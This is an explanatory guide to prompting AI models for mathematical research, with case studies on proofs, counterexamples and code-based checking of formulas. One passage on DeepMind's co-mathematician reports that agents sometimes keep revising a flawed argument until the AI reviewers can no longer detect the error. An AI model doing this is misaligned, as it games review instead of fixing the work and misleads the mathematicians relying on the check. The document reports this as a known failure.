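Removing the paper also hides the fact that the problem is open, which is a good reason to distrust an easy proof. A model that isn't told this may be more likely to force an argument, so balanced wording is especially useful here. The researcher can also put back useful lemmas from the paper, leaving out its title and the word "conjecture".

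It makes sense to include the paper at first and remove it only if the model refuses. Asking for partial progress may prevent a refusal. Javanmard's prompt did this, and Gemini produced useful work even though it identified the conjecture as open. But Karthik used a different model on a different problem, so the wording may not explain the difference.

### Definitions, rigor and permitted tools

A prompt that doesn't include the paper needs to define every term. Woodruff and colleagues recommend clear, self-contained definitions in any case, especially when the notation is unusual. Their account of the Courtade–Kumar problem, for example, sometimes gives a Boolean function the outputs 0 and 1 and sometimes −1 and 1. The largest possible variance is 1/4 under the first convention and 1 under the second, so a model that mixes them up could be wrong by a factor of four.

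Woodruff and colleagues printed one detailed prompt, from the case study on networks of simple classifiers, but not their standing instruction on rigor. Under the printed prompt, Gemini must divide its proof into small lemmas, and a rigorous partial result is preferred to a flawed complete proof. Gemini may call its answer a complete proof only if it has verified every step. Otherwise it must list the lemmas it has proved, identify exactly where the argument stalls and suggest ways forward. The review prompt for the cryptography preprint also distinguished complete proofs from partial ones.

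This allows the model to fail, much as balanced prompting allows it to disagree. In the classifier study, Gemini first wrote one long, incorrect proof. The researchers then gave it the same theorem in a new conversation, using the structured prompt, and this time the proof was correct. Because they changed both the prompt and the conversation, it is unclear how much the wording helped.

The prompt requires Gemini to prove every lemma "from elementary principles", which could keep it from using established results such as Kirszbraun's theorem. The unpublished instruction for the Courtade–Kumar work may have contained a similar line. In that work, Gemini described one answer as "structured partial progress", a phrase that also appears in the printed prompt, and later stopped at a step that it wrote "cannot be derived elementarily" from the material supplied. Woodruff and colleagues suspect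 that instructions meant to prevent hallucinations can make the model too cautious.

The researcher can avoid this problem by saying which tools are acceptable. For the Steiner tree conjecture, a first prompt might read:

> For a graph G with m edges, represent the edge between u and v by the point with 1 in coordinates u and v and 0 elsewhere. Let S(G) be the length of the shortest network connecting these points, with extra junctions allowed. Prove or refute that, among all simple graphs with m edges, the star has the smallest S(G). You may use any published theorem, however advanced, if you state it in full and check its conditions. If you cannot finish, list what you have proved and identify the first gap.

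## Building a proof through dialogue

A first prompt rarely produces a finished proof of a deep open problem. Woodruff and colleagues describe the exchange that usually follows. The researcher first asks the model to digest a paper or a problem statement, and judges from the answer whether it has understood. The researcher then asks for lemmas or calculations small enough to check. If the researcher has an overall strategy, it goes into the prompt as a "scaffold", and the model fills in the details. When a step is wrong, the researcher points out the exact error, such as a bad constant or an unjustified assumption, and the model's next attempt is often correct and sometimes more elegant. Researchers can also abandon a conversation that has gone wrong and start a new one, though the playbook's list leaves this out.

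Scott Aaronson's experience with GPT-5, which Willison (2025) quotes, is an example of specific correction. Aaronson needed help with a proof about quantum complexity classes and got a confident, plausible but wrong answer. He told the model how he knew it was wrong, and its next answer was better. A few rounds like this got him unstuck.

A large project can take far more rounds. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz asked all the frontier models to write a complete paper on a particle-physics calculation from one prompt, and every attempt failed badly. Schwartz (2026) then coached Claude Opus 4.5 through the calculation using only text prompts, never editing a file directly. The paper took two weeks and more than 110 drafts, while he estimates that such a paper usually takes a year.

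With newer models, a very small scaffold is sometimes enough. *Even more on AI and math* (2026) describes how its author tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on an open problem of his own and got only partial progress. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell gave the same model the same problem and suggested that it first try to prove NP-hardness. An NP-hard problem has no efficient algorithm unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (P = NP). The model ran for nearly an hour and solved the problem on the first try. The hint may have made the difference, or O'Donnell may have been lucky, since one success doesn't show how often either prompt would work. In July, GPT-5.6 Pro refuted the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which is 30 years old and concerns routing flows through networks, after only four short prompts, according to *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών* (Nikitas,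 2026).

### A chain of classifiers, step by step

The case study on networks of simple classifiers is the techniques paper's fullest account of a proof that went wrong several times before it was correct. The setup resembles a chain of hospitals that each estimate the probability that a patient has a certain disease. Each hospital sees only some of the test results, plus the estimates of hospitals earlier in the chain. The problem is to determine how close the last hospital's estimate gets to that of a model that sees every result.

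Michael Kearns and colleagues had answered a version of this question for linear regression, which predicts a number. Let D be the number of agents in the chain, and suppose that any M agents in a row see all the inputs between them. The last agent's excess loss, meaning how much worse it does than the best model with all the inputs, is then at most a constant times M/√D. MohammadHossein Bateni and four colleagues wanted a similar theorem for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Their work with Gemini 3 Pro went as follows:

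1. They asked for a theorem like the one for linear regression. Gemini returned a short chain of lemmas and a bound on the last agent's excess loss.
2. The first lemma was correct. If a logistic model is the best possible for its inputs, its prediction error multiplied by any of those inputs averages to zero. Otherwise, changing that input's coefficient would improve the model. The researchers recognized this as the starting point of the proof for linear regression.
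3. The second lemma compared the best model's loss with the loss of any other model on the same inputs. Gemini correctly expressed the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It made a mistake near the end of the proof, which the researchers fixed.
4. For the main theorem, Gemini claimed a stronger bound of M²/D. If M is 10 and D is 10,000, this is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for M/√D. But Gemini had stopped working in short lemmas and wrote one long, incorrect proof. It had also added an assumption that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction.
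5. The researchers kept the statement exactly as it was and asked for a new proof in a fresh conversation, using their structured prompt. This time the proof was correct. The bound in step 4 was therefore valid under the extra assumption, even though Gemini's first argument for it was not.
6. The researchers found the strong-convexity assumption too indirect and asked for something closer to the original theorem, which limits the size of the coefficients. Gemini dropped strong convexity, and the bound weakened to M/√D. The new version limited the coefficients of every agent, whereas the original limited only those of the best overall model. The researchers accepted this and thought they had finished.
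7. They asked Gemini to look for flaws anyway, and it found one they had missed. The proof compared an agent's coefficients with those of the best overall model, which is valid only if both use the same inputs. Gemini suggested putting zeros in the gaps and adding in the coefficients of earlier agents. The researchers rejected this fix because the combined coefficients could grow quickly along the chain, so it was unreasonable to assume a limit on them.
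8. The researchers noticed that the proof mainly needed the first lemma for an agent and its own inputs. They cut the assumption back to a limit on the best model's coefficients, suggested that Gemini use the lemma, and supplied the structured prompt again. Gemini reused the sound parts, added new lemmas and proved the bound of M/√D.

The final proof divides the chain into blocks of M agents. Loss never increases along the chain, because each agent can copy the one before it. The first agent's loss is below 1 and there are about D/M blocks, so in at least one block the loss falls by no more than roughly M/D. Predictions hardly change within that block. For any input, some agent in the block sees it and, by the first lemma, has an error unrelated to it. The last agent in the block makes almost the same predictions, so its error is almost unrelated to every input, and even a model that sees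 every input could improve on it only slightly. The square root appears because a small fall in loss limits the square of the change in predictions.

Gemini wrote nearly all of the proofs, while the researchers decided which theorem to pursue. At step 5 they had a correct proof of a stronger bound, but it relied on an assumption they could not easily justify, so they accepted a weaker bound to remove it. At step 8 Gemini identified the flaw but proposed a poor fix, and the researchers found a better one.

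### What to carry into a fresh conversation

The structured prompt includes a request for rigor and refers to an attached PDF with the current state of the proof, which Gemini helped develop and the researchers refined. By starting a new conversation with this file, the researchers can leave out the failed arguments and keep the lemmas they have checked.

This probably matters because a model works from the whole conversation each time it replies, so an answer that follows a long, flawed proof is based partly on that proof. Petrov and colleagues found that models more readily "prove" a false theorem they appear to have proposed themselves, which fits this explanation, although the experiment did not test restarts.

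It makes sense to correct a local mistake within the conversation and to restart when the whole approach is wrong. In the classifier case, the slip in the second lemma needed only a small repair, but the main theorem needed a new proof. To prepare for a restart, a researcher can keep a separate document of definitions, checked lemmas and the exact statement still to prove. It also helps to list any assumptions the model has added, since a new conversation will otherwise inherit them unnoticed, as happened with strong convexity at step 5.

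### Max-Cut: a proof the researcher couldn't follow

Gemini gave Euiwoong Lee, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, a proof that looked natural and sound but used mathematics he did not know well enough to check.

The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The Goemans–Williamson algorithm first solves an easier version, in which it assigns each point an arrow of length 1 so that linked points have arrows pointing in opposite directions as far as possible. It then cuts the space in two with a random slice through the center and groups the points by which side their arrows fall on. On average, the number of links between the groups is at least 0.878 times the maximum possible.

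Complexity theorists had shown that if P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 0.878 for every network. OpenAI's proof of the conjecture has a Lean certificate, according to Aaronson, so anyone who wants to beat that figure has to look at special cases.

Lee was interested in the case where all the arrows fit into a space with a small number of dimensions, d. Researchers had already improved on 0.878 for two and three dimensions, but he knew of no answer even for four. While reading a paper about networks with few links per point, he realized that its method would also work here if he could prove one geometric statement.

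The statement is about n arrows in d dimensions, no two of which point in nearly opposite directions. A random slice through the center divides the arrows into two sides, and Lee needed the squared difference between the two counts to be at least C × n² on average, for some positive C that depends only on d. In other words, random slices must often be lopsided. This helps because, after the slice, the algorithm moves individual points to the other group whenever that adds crossing links, which is more likely when most of a point's neighbors are on one side.

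Lee gave Gemini only the geometric question and left out Max-Cut altogether. He had done the decomposition himself, and the remaining piece needed no knowledge of the surrounding literature. Gemini's argument was roughly this:

1. Replace the finite list of arrows with a distribution of mass over the surface of a sphere.
2. Show that one of the permitted distributions gives the smallest possible average squared difference.
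3. Suppose this smallest value is zero. Then the distribution must be symmetric, with equal mass in opposite directions.
4. The rule against nearly opposite arrows forbids such a distribution, so the smallest value must be greater than zero.

Lee got stuck on two of these steps. Step 2 depends on measure theory, the general theory of size and probability, which researchers rarely use in this way to design approximation algorithms. Step 3 uses spherical harmonics, which play the same role on a sphere as sine waves do on a circle. Lee's only formal training in analysis was an undergraduate course almost twenty years earlier.

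Lee asked Gemini for the reference behind each nontrivial step, searched for it himself, and pasted what he found into the conversation. After several rounds, Gemini produced a longer proof that begins with five outside results, including the Stone–Weierstrass and Riesz representation theorems, and builds the rest from lemmas. Lee could follow this version. He made minor edits and added two footnotes to justify particular steps. Gemini had also reworked its argument for symmetry, so the proof was partly new and needed checking from the beginning.

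Looking up a theorem shows that it exists and what conditions it requires. The researcher still has to check that the proof meets those conditions, but this is much easier with the theorem's exact wording. In the Courtade–Kumar case, for instance, having the exact statement of the inequality that Gemini misapplied would have made the mistake easier to see.

For every fixed d, an efficient algorithm turns a d-dimensional solution of the easier problem into a division worth at least 0.878 + C(d) times that solution's value, where C(d) is greater than zero. The proof shows that a smallest value exists and is not zero, but it doesn't calculate that value or give a formula for C(d). The improvement for four dimensions could be 0.01 or one part in a billion. Lee calls the new answer "not completely satisfactory" because the improvement is not explicit, whereas researchers already have an explicit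 improvement of roughly 1/(k² log k) for networks in which each point has at most k links.

### Fortnow's eight-prompt paper

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist at the Illinois Institute of Technology, wrote an entire paper through dialogue with Gemini 3 Pro. He worked in Google Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in AI agent, because he thinks of LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, as code that produces a paper.

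Fortnow chose a small theorem of his own that he had never written up. It concerns an enormous table of 0s and 1s that has either a row of all 1s or a column of all 0s. The table cannot have both, because the row and column would cross. The decision problem is to say which one the table has, and the search problem is to find it. Jin-Yi Cai had shown that a randomized algorithm can solve the decision problem with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a given row contains a 0. Fortnow's theorem is that the search problem is equivalent to TFNP<sup>NP</sup>, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked with the oracle's help. This class is probably harder than the decision problem.

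Fortnow first asked for a plan, and Gemini saved one in a file that set out the two directions of the proof and identified the harder one. The plan had the right ideas but left out Cai's result and the contrast between search and decision, so Fortnow had Gemini add both, along with a corollary. Then he typed "Proceed." He had expected to guide Gemini through the proof, but it found one on its own.

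Gemini's proof of the corollary was wrong because it assumed that one class of problems lies inside another, which is an open question. Fortnow pointed this out and named a reduction that would work instead, and Gemini corrected the proof in its next reply. He then told it to replace phrases like "it is known" with details and to spell out the central construction. The remaining prompts covered the title, the citations and an acknowledgment that AI had generated the paper. Fortnow counts eight prompts, excluding requests to compile the file. The printed transcript has ten, counted the same way, but the work was still quick.

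The plan file is also useful for longer papers, because correcting an outline takes much less effort than correcting a finished proof. Fortnow suggests that researchers could write such files themselves and include instructions about how they like their papers written. He imagines mathematicians eventually working on these files without ever looking at the LaTeX.

The experiment was an easy test in some ways. Fortnow already knew that the theorem was true, and he says it isn't technically difficult. In a post on 25 November 2025, he called it "maybe more of an observation" (Fortnow, 2025). He also knew the field well enough to recognize that the corollary's proof presented an open question as a fact. A newcomer might easily have missed the false step, since nothing else in the proof pointed to the error.

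Fortnow compared the process to advising a graduate student on a first paper, but wrote that "it felt wrong, like I cheated somehow." He had felt something similar in the 1980s, when LaTeX made one of his papers look far better than it deserved. Soon all papers looked the same, and he wonders whether AI will make them all read the same. A philosopher had prompted the experiment by warning that easier writing would lead to less important papers, though Fortnow thought it might bring out useful results that researchers would otherwise never publish.

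### A workspace for longer projects

Lee had to move references between his browser and the chat, and Bateni's team had to keep track of which lemmas were sound. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that takes over much of this work. The system uses Gemini models without special training, and Google has released it to only a small number of mathematicians.

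The user talks mainly to a "project coordinator" agent. The coordinator asks questions about the problem, proposes a research question and a list of goals, and waits for the user's approval. It then assigns each goal to one or more workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can ask other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof with Deep Think. The agents share files, and the user can redirect them at any time.

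One demonstration involves finding an upper limit on the area of a sofa that can turn both left and right around right-angled corners in a corridor. The goals are to review earlier methods, build a program for a rigorous search, and run it. When the search proves too slow, the coordinator asks the user for a better way to rule out cases. The user suggests one and asks for more workstreams while the existing ones continue.

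Each workstream produces a LaTeX report with margin notes that record where claims came from. AI reviewers must all approve the report before the system marks the work as complete. Failed attempts stay in the project's files so that the user and the agents can learn from them.

Marc Lackenby used the system to settle a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open problems in group theory. A presentation describes a group by a list of generators and the equations they satisfy, called relations. The question was whether every finite group has a finite presentation in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite. The coordinator set up one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. An agent found presentations that lacked the property, but the workstream did not treat this as a disproof, because the same group can have many presentations.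 One of the AI reviewers then noticed a way to prove that every finite group has such a presentation.

The resulting proof had a gap, and the system marked it as incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway, found the strategy "really, really clever", and realized he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the completed proof, which answers the question with a yes. Lackenby then generalized the result and sent his revised paper back for another review, which caught two minor problems. He thinks the system works best for people who already know the area. His experience supports this, since a user who stopped at the "incorrect" label would have missed the proof.

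Gergely Bérczi supplied much more background at the start, uploading a note that covered several conjectures about the coefficients in an expansion, known methods, and a direction suggested by earlier experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs. An early calculation showed that one conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2 but seemed to hold for larger n, so the agents corrected the statement before trying to prove it. The system produced proofs of two conjectures, which mathematicians were still checking when the paper appeared. Bérczi also noticed an important idea in a margin note and asked about it in the chat. He warned that using the system well takes skill.

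Semon Rezchikov got a short proof of a lemma that essentially resolved a technical question in his research on Hamiltonian systems, a mathematical framework for describing motion. The proof held up under careful checking. He also valued a failed attempt because the system quickly showed him that an idea he might have spent a week on would not work.

Zheng and colleagues say that DeepMind researchers did not supervise any of this work, but the three mathematicians had ties to DeepMind. Lackenby advised on the system's workflow and interface, and Rezchikov tested it in depth and requested features. Bérczi co-authored a DeepMind paper on a different mathematics system that came out the same month, according to Aarhus University. Other users found the co-mathematician less helpful, but Zheng and colleagues do not say how many.

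The benchmark results are stronger evidence that the workspace itself helps. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it builds on, scored 19%. On one problem from a separate internal test, the co-mathematician found the exact theorems it needed in published papers, the same kind of lookup that Lee did by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think tried more general theorems and could not match their conditions to the problem.

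The FrontierMath comparison is not quite fair, because the co-mathematician had no limit on model calls and probably used more computation than the systems it beat. It also received no human input after the initial question. The scores therefore provide some evidence about the effect of parallel workstreams, tools and automated review, but they don't measure the value of a mathematician's guidance.

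An agent that cannot repair a bad argument sometimes keeps revising it until the reviewers can no longer detect the error. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare. In other cases the agents never agree and their reasoning gets worse with each round, which users call a "death spiral". Early users learned to recognize this and to trust the output less. They also had to get used to seeing doubtful arguments in beautifully typeset documents, which mathematicians tend to associate with careful work.

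## Testing a conjecture with counterexamples and code

Time spent trying to prove a false conjecture is mostly wasted, so it makes sense to look for a counterexample before starting a long proof. Suppose a researcher expects a proof to take 80 hours, and a one-hour search with a model has a 10% chance of finding a counterexample. The search takes one hour and saves eight on average. A small counterexample is also easier to check than a long proof.

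Woodruff and colleagues suggest two requests: a specific object that violates the conjecture, such as a graph or a matrix, and code that checks small cases. The model should also show that its object meets every condition in the conjecture, since breaking one of them is the easiest way to produce a fake counterexample. For a conjecture about dividing items among recipients, the prompt might read:

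> Before trying to prove this conjecture, look for the smallest counterexample. Start with two recipients and three items. List every value in a table and show that the values satisfy each condition in the definitions. Write a program that checks all arrival orders using exact fractions. If you find no counterexample, list the sizes and values you tested and the case that came closest to failing.

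The case closest to a counterexample is useful for deciding where to search next. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the conjecture is true. For example, if Mahdavifar and Beirami are right about senders who keep several bits, checking every case up to seven would miss the failure at eight.

### Copying an item or moving it

The greedy algorithm gives each arriving item to whoever gains most from it. Websites face a version of this allocation problem when they assign each page view to an advertiser. The counterexample for the algorithm is small enough to work through in full.

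The values must have diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. An item never adds more value to a collection than it would to a smaller part of that collection. An extra item also never lowers a recipient's total value.

When an adversary chooses the order, greedy still achieves at least half of the best possible total, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. Korula, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam (2017) prove in *Online Submodular Welfare Maximization* that greedy achieves at least 50.52% on average when the order is random. They leave open whether it achieves 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

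The same three researchers proposed the conjecture in 2015 as a step toward a better guarantee. It compares two ways of changing an arrival order. One moves an item to the end, and the other leaves the item in place but adds a second copy at the end. For each item in turn, record what greedy gains from the last arrival. Then add up these gains and average the total over all orders. The conjecture is that

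average total gain from the copies ≤ average total gain from the moved items.

The total gain from the copies limits how far the greedy algorithm can fall short of the best division. If recipients would gain little from a second copy of everything, the greedy division must be close to the best one. A proof of the conjecture would have raised the guarantee to 56.7%.

Gemini's counterexample has two recipients and three items, here called A, B and C:

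| Items held | Value to recipient 1 | Value to recipient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1 | 10 |
| B | 10.1 | 7 |
| C | 10.1 | 11 |
| A and B | 15.2 | 17 |
| A and C | 20.2 | 16 |
| B and C | 20.2 | 16 |
| A, B and C | 25.3 | 21 |

The returns do diminish. For example, recipient 2 gains 11 from C alone, 9 from adding it after B, 6 after A and 4 after both. Recipient 1's values are whole numbers plus 0.1 per item, which prevents ties.

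Suppose the items arrive in the order A, B, C:

1. A is worth 10.1 to recipient 1 and 10 to recipient 2, so recipient 1 gets it.
2. B would add 15.2 − 10.1 = 5.1 for recipient 1 and 7 for recipient 2, so recipient 2 gets it.
3. C would add 20.2 − 10.1 = 10.1 for recipient 1 and 16 − 7 = 9 for recipient 2, so recipient 1 gets it.
4. Now offer a second copy of each item separately. A recipient gains nothing from a copy of an item they already have, so the copy goes to the other one. The copy of A adds 17 − 7 = 10, the copy of B adds 25.3 − 20.2 = 5.1, and the copy of C adds 9. The total is 24.1.

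In the order B, A, C, recipient 1 gets B and C, and recipient 2 gets A. The copies of A, B and C add 5.1, 7 and 6, for a total of 18.1. In each of the other four orders, recipient 1 gets A and B, and recipient 2 gets C. The copies add 5, 5 and 10.1, for a total of 20.1.

The six totals sum to 24.1 + 18.1 + 4 × 20.1 = 122.6, so the average is 122.6/6, or about 20.43. Greedy gains 5.1 from A when A comes last, 5.1 from B when B comes last, and 10.1 from C when C comes last, whatever the order of the other two. These gains add up to 20.3, the other side of the inequality. Since 20.43 is greater than 20.3, the conjecture is false.

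The difference is less than 1%, and only the order A, B, C gives a copy total above 20.3. Someone who tried two or three orders by hand could easily have concluded that the conjecture was true.

The refutation rules out the proposed route to 56.7%, but it provides very little evidence about how well greedy performs. Even in this example, greedy averages about 27.03 out of a best possible 30.2, or roughly 90%. The proven guarantee of 50.52% still stands, and another argument might establish 56.7% or 63.2%. A slightly weaker version of the inequality might also be true, because Gemini's example only narrowly violates the original. Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam, who wrote up the refutation of their own conjecture, conclude that copies interact with earlier choices in more complex ways than the comparison suggested.

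### Counterexamples that need a proof

Refuting a conjecture can take more than arithmetic. Simina Brânzei, Ioannis Panageas and Dimitris Paparas were studying how to find a local minimum in a network, a point whose value is no higher than its neighbors'. Each value lookup counts as one query, and the algorithm must send its queries in two batches. The researchers suspected that on expanders, which are sparse but very well-connected networks, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of points, n.

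Gemini refuted this conjecture with an algorithm that needs at most a constant times n/log n queries. An algorithm can be a counterexample to a claim that no fast method exists. The refutation depends on a proof that the query limit holds as the networks grow, so trying the algorithm on a few networks would not have been enough.

Lemmas inside a proof also need testing. Benjamin Przybocki and Bernardo Subercaseaux asked Gemini to improve a bound on the cost of splitting any network into bicliques, which are pieces where every point on one side connects to every point on the other. Gemini's attempt contained an important idea they had missed, along with several mistakes. It gave one constant as about 0.31966 instead of about 0.13933, an error that a line of code would have caught. The lemma containing the main idea was also false as stated, which Gemini found only when asked to prove it rigorously.

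The researchers repaired the lemma by changing its formula for points with very few or very many connections. They then used it to reduce the constant in the bound from 0.5 to 0.4999. They think Gemini went wrong by optimizing the constant too aggressively, which led to algebra it could not handle. Asking for any improvement first and optimizing later is probably better.

### A loop that tests formulas automatically

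Researchers can also automate this kind of testing. In a neuro-symbolic loop, the model proposes a formula and writes code to evaluate it, and another program compares the results with known values. The main example in the techniques paper concerns cosmic strings, thread-like defects that may have formed in the early universe. Physicists became more interested in them after pulsar observations revealed a background of gravitational waves that such strings could help explain.

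A loop of cosmic string would emit gravitational waves at a series of frequencies numbered N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The power at each frequency is proportional to I(N, α)/N², where

I(N, α) = ∫ f(e₁) f(e₂) dΩ and f(t) = [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²).

The integral covers every direction in space. For each direction, e₁ and e₂ are the cosines of its angles with two fixed directions separated by the angle α. The denominator of f is zero when t is 1 or −1. The numerator is zero there too, so the integral is finite, but near those points a computer has to divide one tiny number by another. The function also oscillates faster as N grows, which makes direct calculation slow and unreliable.

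Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, give a fuller account of the loop than the techniques paper:

1. The researchers gave Deep Think the integral and asked for an analytical formula, together with a Python function that takes N and α and returns the answer.
2. Deep Think proposed a mathematical expression and wrote code to evaluate it.
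3. A separate program ran the code at random values of N and α and compared the results with high-precision numerical integration. The prompt did not include the correct values.
4. If the code crashed or gave unstable results, the program added the error message and the size of the numerical error to the model's context.
5. A search algorithm chose which attempt to develop next. It balanced attempts that had scored well against those it had barely explored, and it abandoned branches that failed.

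The system explored about 600 candidates and discarded more than 80% of them because of algebraic mistakes or numerical instability. Doing this by hand in a chat window would have been tedious.

The search method comes from *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün and colleagues, 2025). A later version of that paper uses the cosmic-string problem to show how to design a score, and warns that inventing a suitable one for a new problem takes expertise and creativity. The score was easy to define here because a computer could already estimate the integral. The loop needs a reliable baseline like this to correct the model.

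A Python function that performed the numerical integration would match the baseline perfectly without providing a formula. So the researchers asked for an elegant closed-form solution and, in at least one later prompt, prohibited numerical integration.

### Forbidding a method to find another

Once Deep Think had a working solution, the researchers wrote a new prompt that described the method it used, prohibited that method, and told the model to try another if its plan relied on it. This technique, called negative prompting, helped the system find six methods in total.

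Three of the methods write f as a power series in t. Two use Legendre polynomials, a standard family of functions that turns the integral into a single sum. One finds the coefficients by solving a matrix equation, and the other calculates each coefficient from the earlier ones. The sixth uses Gegenbauer polynomials. Finding each coefficient then involves multiplying f by 1 − t², which cancels the troublesome denominator, before integrating.

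All six methods are similarly accurate when N is below about 15, but the three power-series methods become inaccurate for larger N. Their series contain huge terms with alternating signs that should almost cancel. At N = 20 and α = 90 degrees, the largest terms are around 10²⁶, while the final answer is about 60. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding errors of around 10¹⁰ can remain after the cancellation. One of Gemini's programs for a power-series method keeps at least 60 digits to avoid these errors.

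The two papers disagree about the order in which Gemini found its methods. Woodruff and colleagues write that Gemini tried power series first, saw from its code that they were unstable, and "autonomously pivoted" to better methods. According to Brenner and colleagues, Gemini found the Gegenbauer and Legendre solutions first, and the researchers then forbade those methods to push it toward alternatives such as power series. The second account is more convincing because it includes the prompt, which describes the Gegenbauer method in detail and rules it out.

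If that account is right, Gemini produced the unstable methods because the researchers had ruled out the better ones, so the methods weren't early mistakes that the loop corrected. Negative prompting added variety here but not better ways to compute the answer. The variety was still useful, because a technique from one of the unstable methods later helped Deep Think derive a simple approximation for large N. A second method can also help check the first, provided the two don't share a mistake.

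### How closed is the final formula?

The Gegenbauer method initially expressed each coefficient as an infinite sum. One of the researchers gave the results to a larger version of Deep Think in a new session and asked it to check the proofs and look for simplifications. The model corrected the recurrence in one of the Legendre methods, which was missing a factor of 4j + 1 in a denominator. It then found that the two methods were equivalent, which suggested a way to remove the infinite sum.

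The sum starts at term j and continues forever. It equals the total of all the terms minus the terms before j, and there are only finitely many of those. The total has a known value, C₀ = ½ Cin(2Nπ), where Cin is a standard function called the cosine integral. If the terms are b₀, b₂, b₄ and so on, then

b₂ⱼ + b₂ⱼ₊₂ + … = C₀ − (b₀ + b₂ + … + b₂ⱼ₋₂).

Oddly, the numerical tests did not catch the missing factor. Neither paper explains why, but the tests ran only Gemini's Python code, which could have been right even though the formula in the written derivation was wrong. A researcher who plans to publish the derivation should check it separately, even when the code passes every test.

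Brenner and colleagues describe this final step as a handoff between a person and AI, "rather than a fully autonomous pipeline", but in their abstract they present the paper as a demonstration of AI "autonomously solving" an open problem. The search ran by itself for long stretches, but a person decided when to bring in the stronger model and what to ask it.

Both papers also describe the result as a closed form, which usually means a formula with a finite number of standard operations. This is true of each coefficient but not of the integral, which is still an infinite sum:

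I(N, α) = 4π × Σ C₂ⱼ² P₂ⱼ(cos α) / (4j + 1), for j = 0, 1, 2, …

Here, C₂ⱼ is a coefficient and P₂ⱼ is a Legendre polynomial. Woodruff and colleagues call the expression a closed form "with an infinite number of terms". They also list the method's running time as constant, whereas Brenner and colleagues say it grows in proportion to N. Linear growth makes more sense because a larger N requires more terms. The matrix method was the fastest in their measurements.

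The follow-up paper does contain a closed formula, but it is an approximation for large N:

I(N, α) ≈ (4π / sin² α) × [γ + ln(Nπ sin α) + cos α ln tan(α/2)],

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Deep Think first derived only the leading part. When the researchers compared it with numerical results, they found that they needed the next term as well and asked for it. This produced another infinite series, which Deep Think simplified after further prompting. The formula misses some differences between odd and even N at N = 10, but the fit improves at 100 and 1,000.

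The problem may have been a smaller obstacle than the "roadblock in theoretical astrophysics" that Woodruff and colleagues describe. In *Gravitational Radiation Power Spectrum of Garfinkle-Vachaspati Cosmic String Loops* (2024), Storm and Scherrer wrote that they could derive an exact expression, but that it would be "quite cumbersome" and provide little insight. Their method did not work for odd N, where they relied on numerical evidence. Scherrer returned to the problem with GPT-5 in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), but Brenner and colleagues describe the results as partial and do not claim that the problem has deep significance for physics.

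### Why Python helped Aletheia so little

Code helped Feng and colleagues much less. Giving their model access to Python led to "only marginal improvements" in its calculation errors, though they don't give figures. They suggest that Gemini was already good at the calculations involved and that further gains might require more specialized tools.

This may be consistent with the cosmic-string result. Aletheia worked on proofs, and without tools the model's hallucinations were mainly invented citations, with calculation errors a smaller problem. Running Python doesn't show whether a cited theorem exists. In the cosmic-string work, every candidate had a numerical answer to match, and the system ran the test every time instead of making code an optional tool for the model.

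The baseline was probably at least as important as Python. If a model misunderstands a problem and writes a program based on the same misunderstanding, the program will confirm the wrong answer, but an independent calculation can expose the mistake. Brenner and colleagues did not run the search without feedback, so their paper doesn't show how much the loop improved Deep Think's performance. The high rate of discarded candidates shows only that there were many faulty ones to catch.

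The biclique example is a good reason to run code even when working in a chat window. Gemini got an important constant wrong by more than a factor of two, though it may calculate well on average. Checking a constant takes seconds, so it is worth doing even if the chance of finding an error is small.

### When running code settles the question

A program can settle a conjecture when a single explicit example would refute it and the program can check that example exactly. The greedy counterexample is one case, and the Jacobian conjecture is a more famous one. It concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, each given by a polynomial in the inputs. A grid of derivatives describes how such a map stretches space near each point. The grid's determinant is a single number calculated from its entries. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere,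 another polynomial map undoes the first.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives Mathematica code that verifies it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it in Isabelle, a proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Software can expand the polynomials exactly, without numerical approximation, then confirm that the determinant is constant and that two different inputs produce the same output, so the map cannot be undone.

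Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A researcher with a similar problem should ask the model to propose examples with some structure, and use code to test them, rather than rely on a program that tries every small polynomial.

Code can also prove a statement about a finite number of cases by checking them all. It cannot extend the result to infinitely many cases without an argument that reduces them to a finite check. When a formula is tested at random points, a clear mismatch is good evidence that the formula or the code is wrong. Agreement is weaker than a check of every case, because the formula could still be wrong at untested values or by an amount too small to notice. The close fit of the large-N formula for cosmic strings is therefore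 strong evidence for it, but not a proof.

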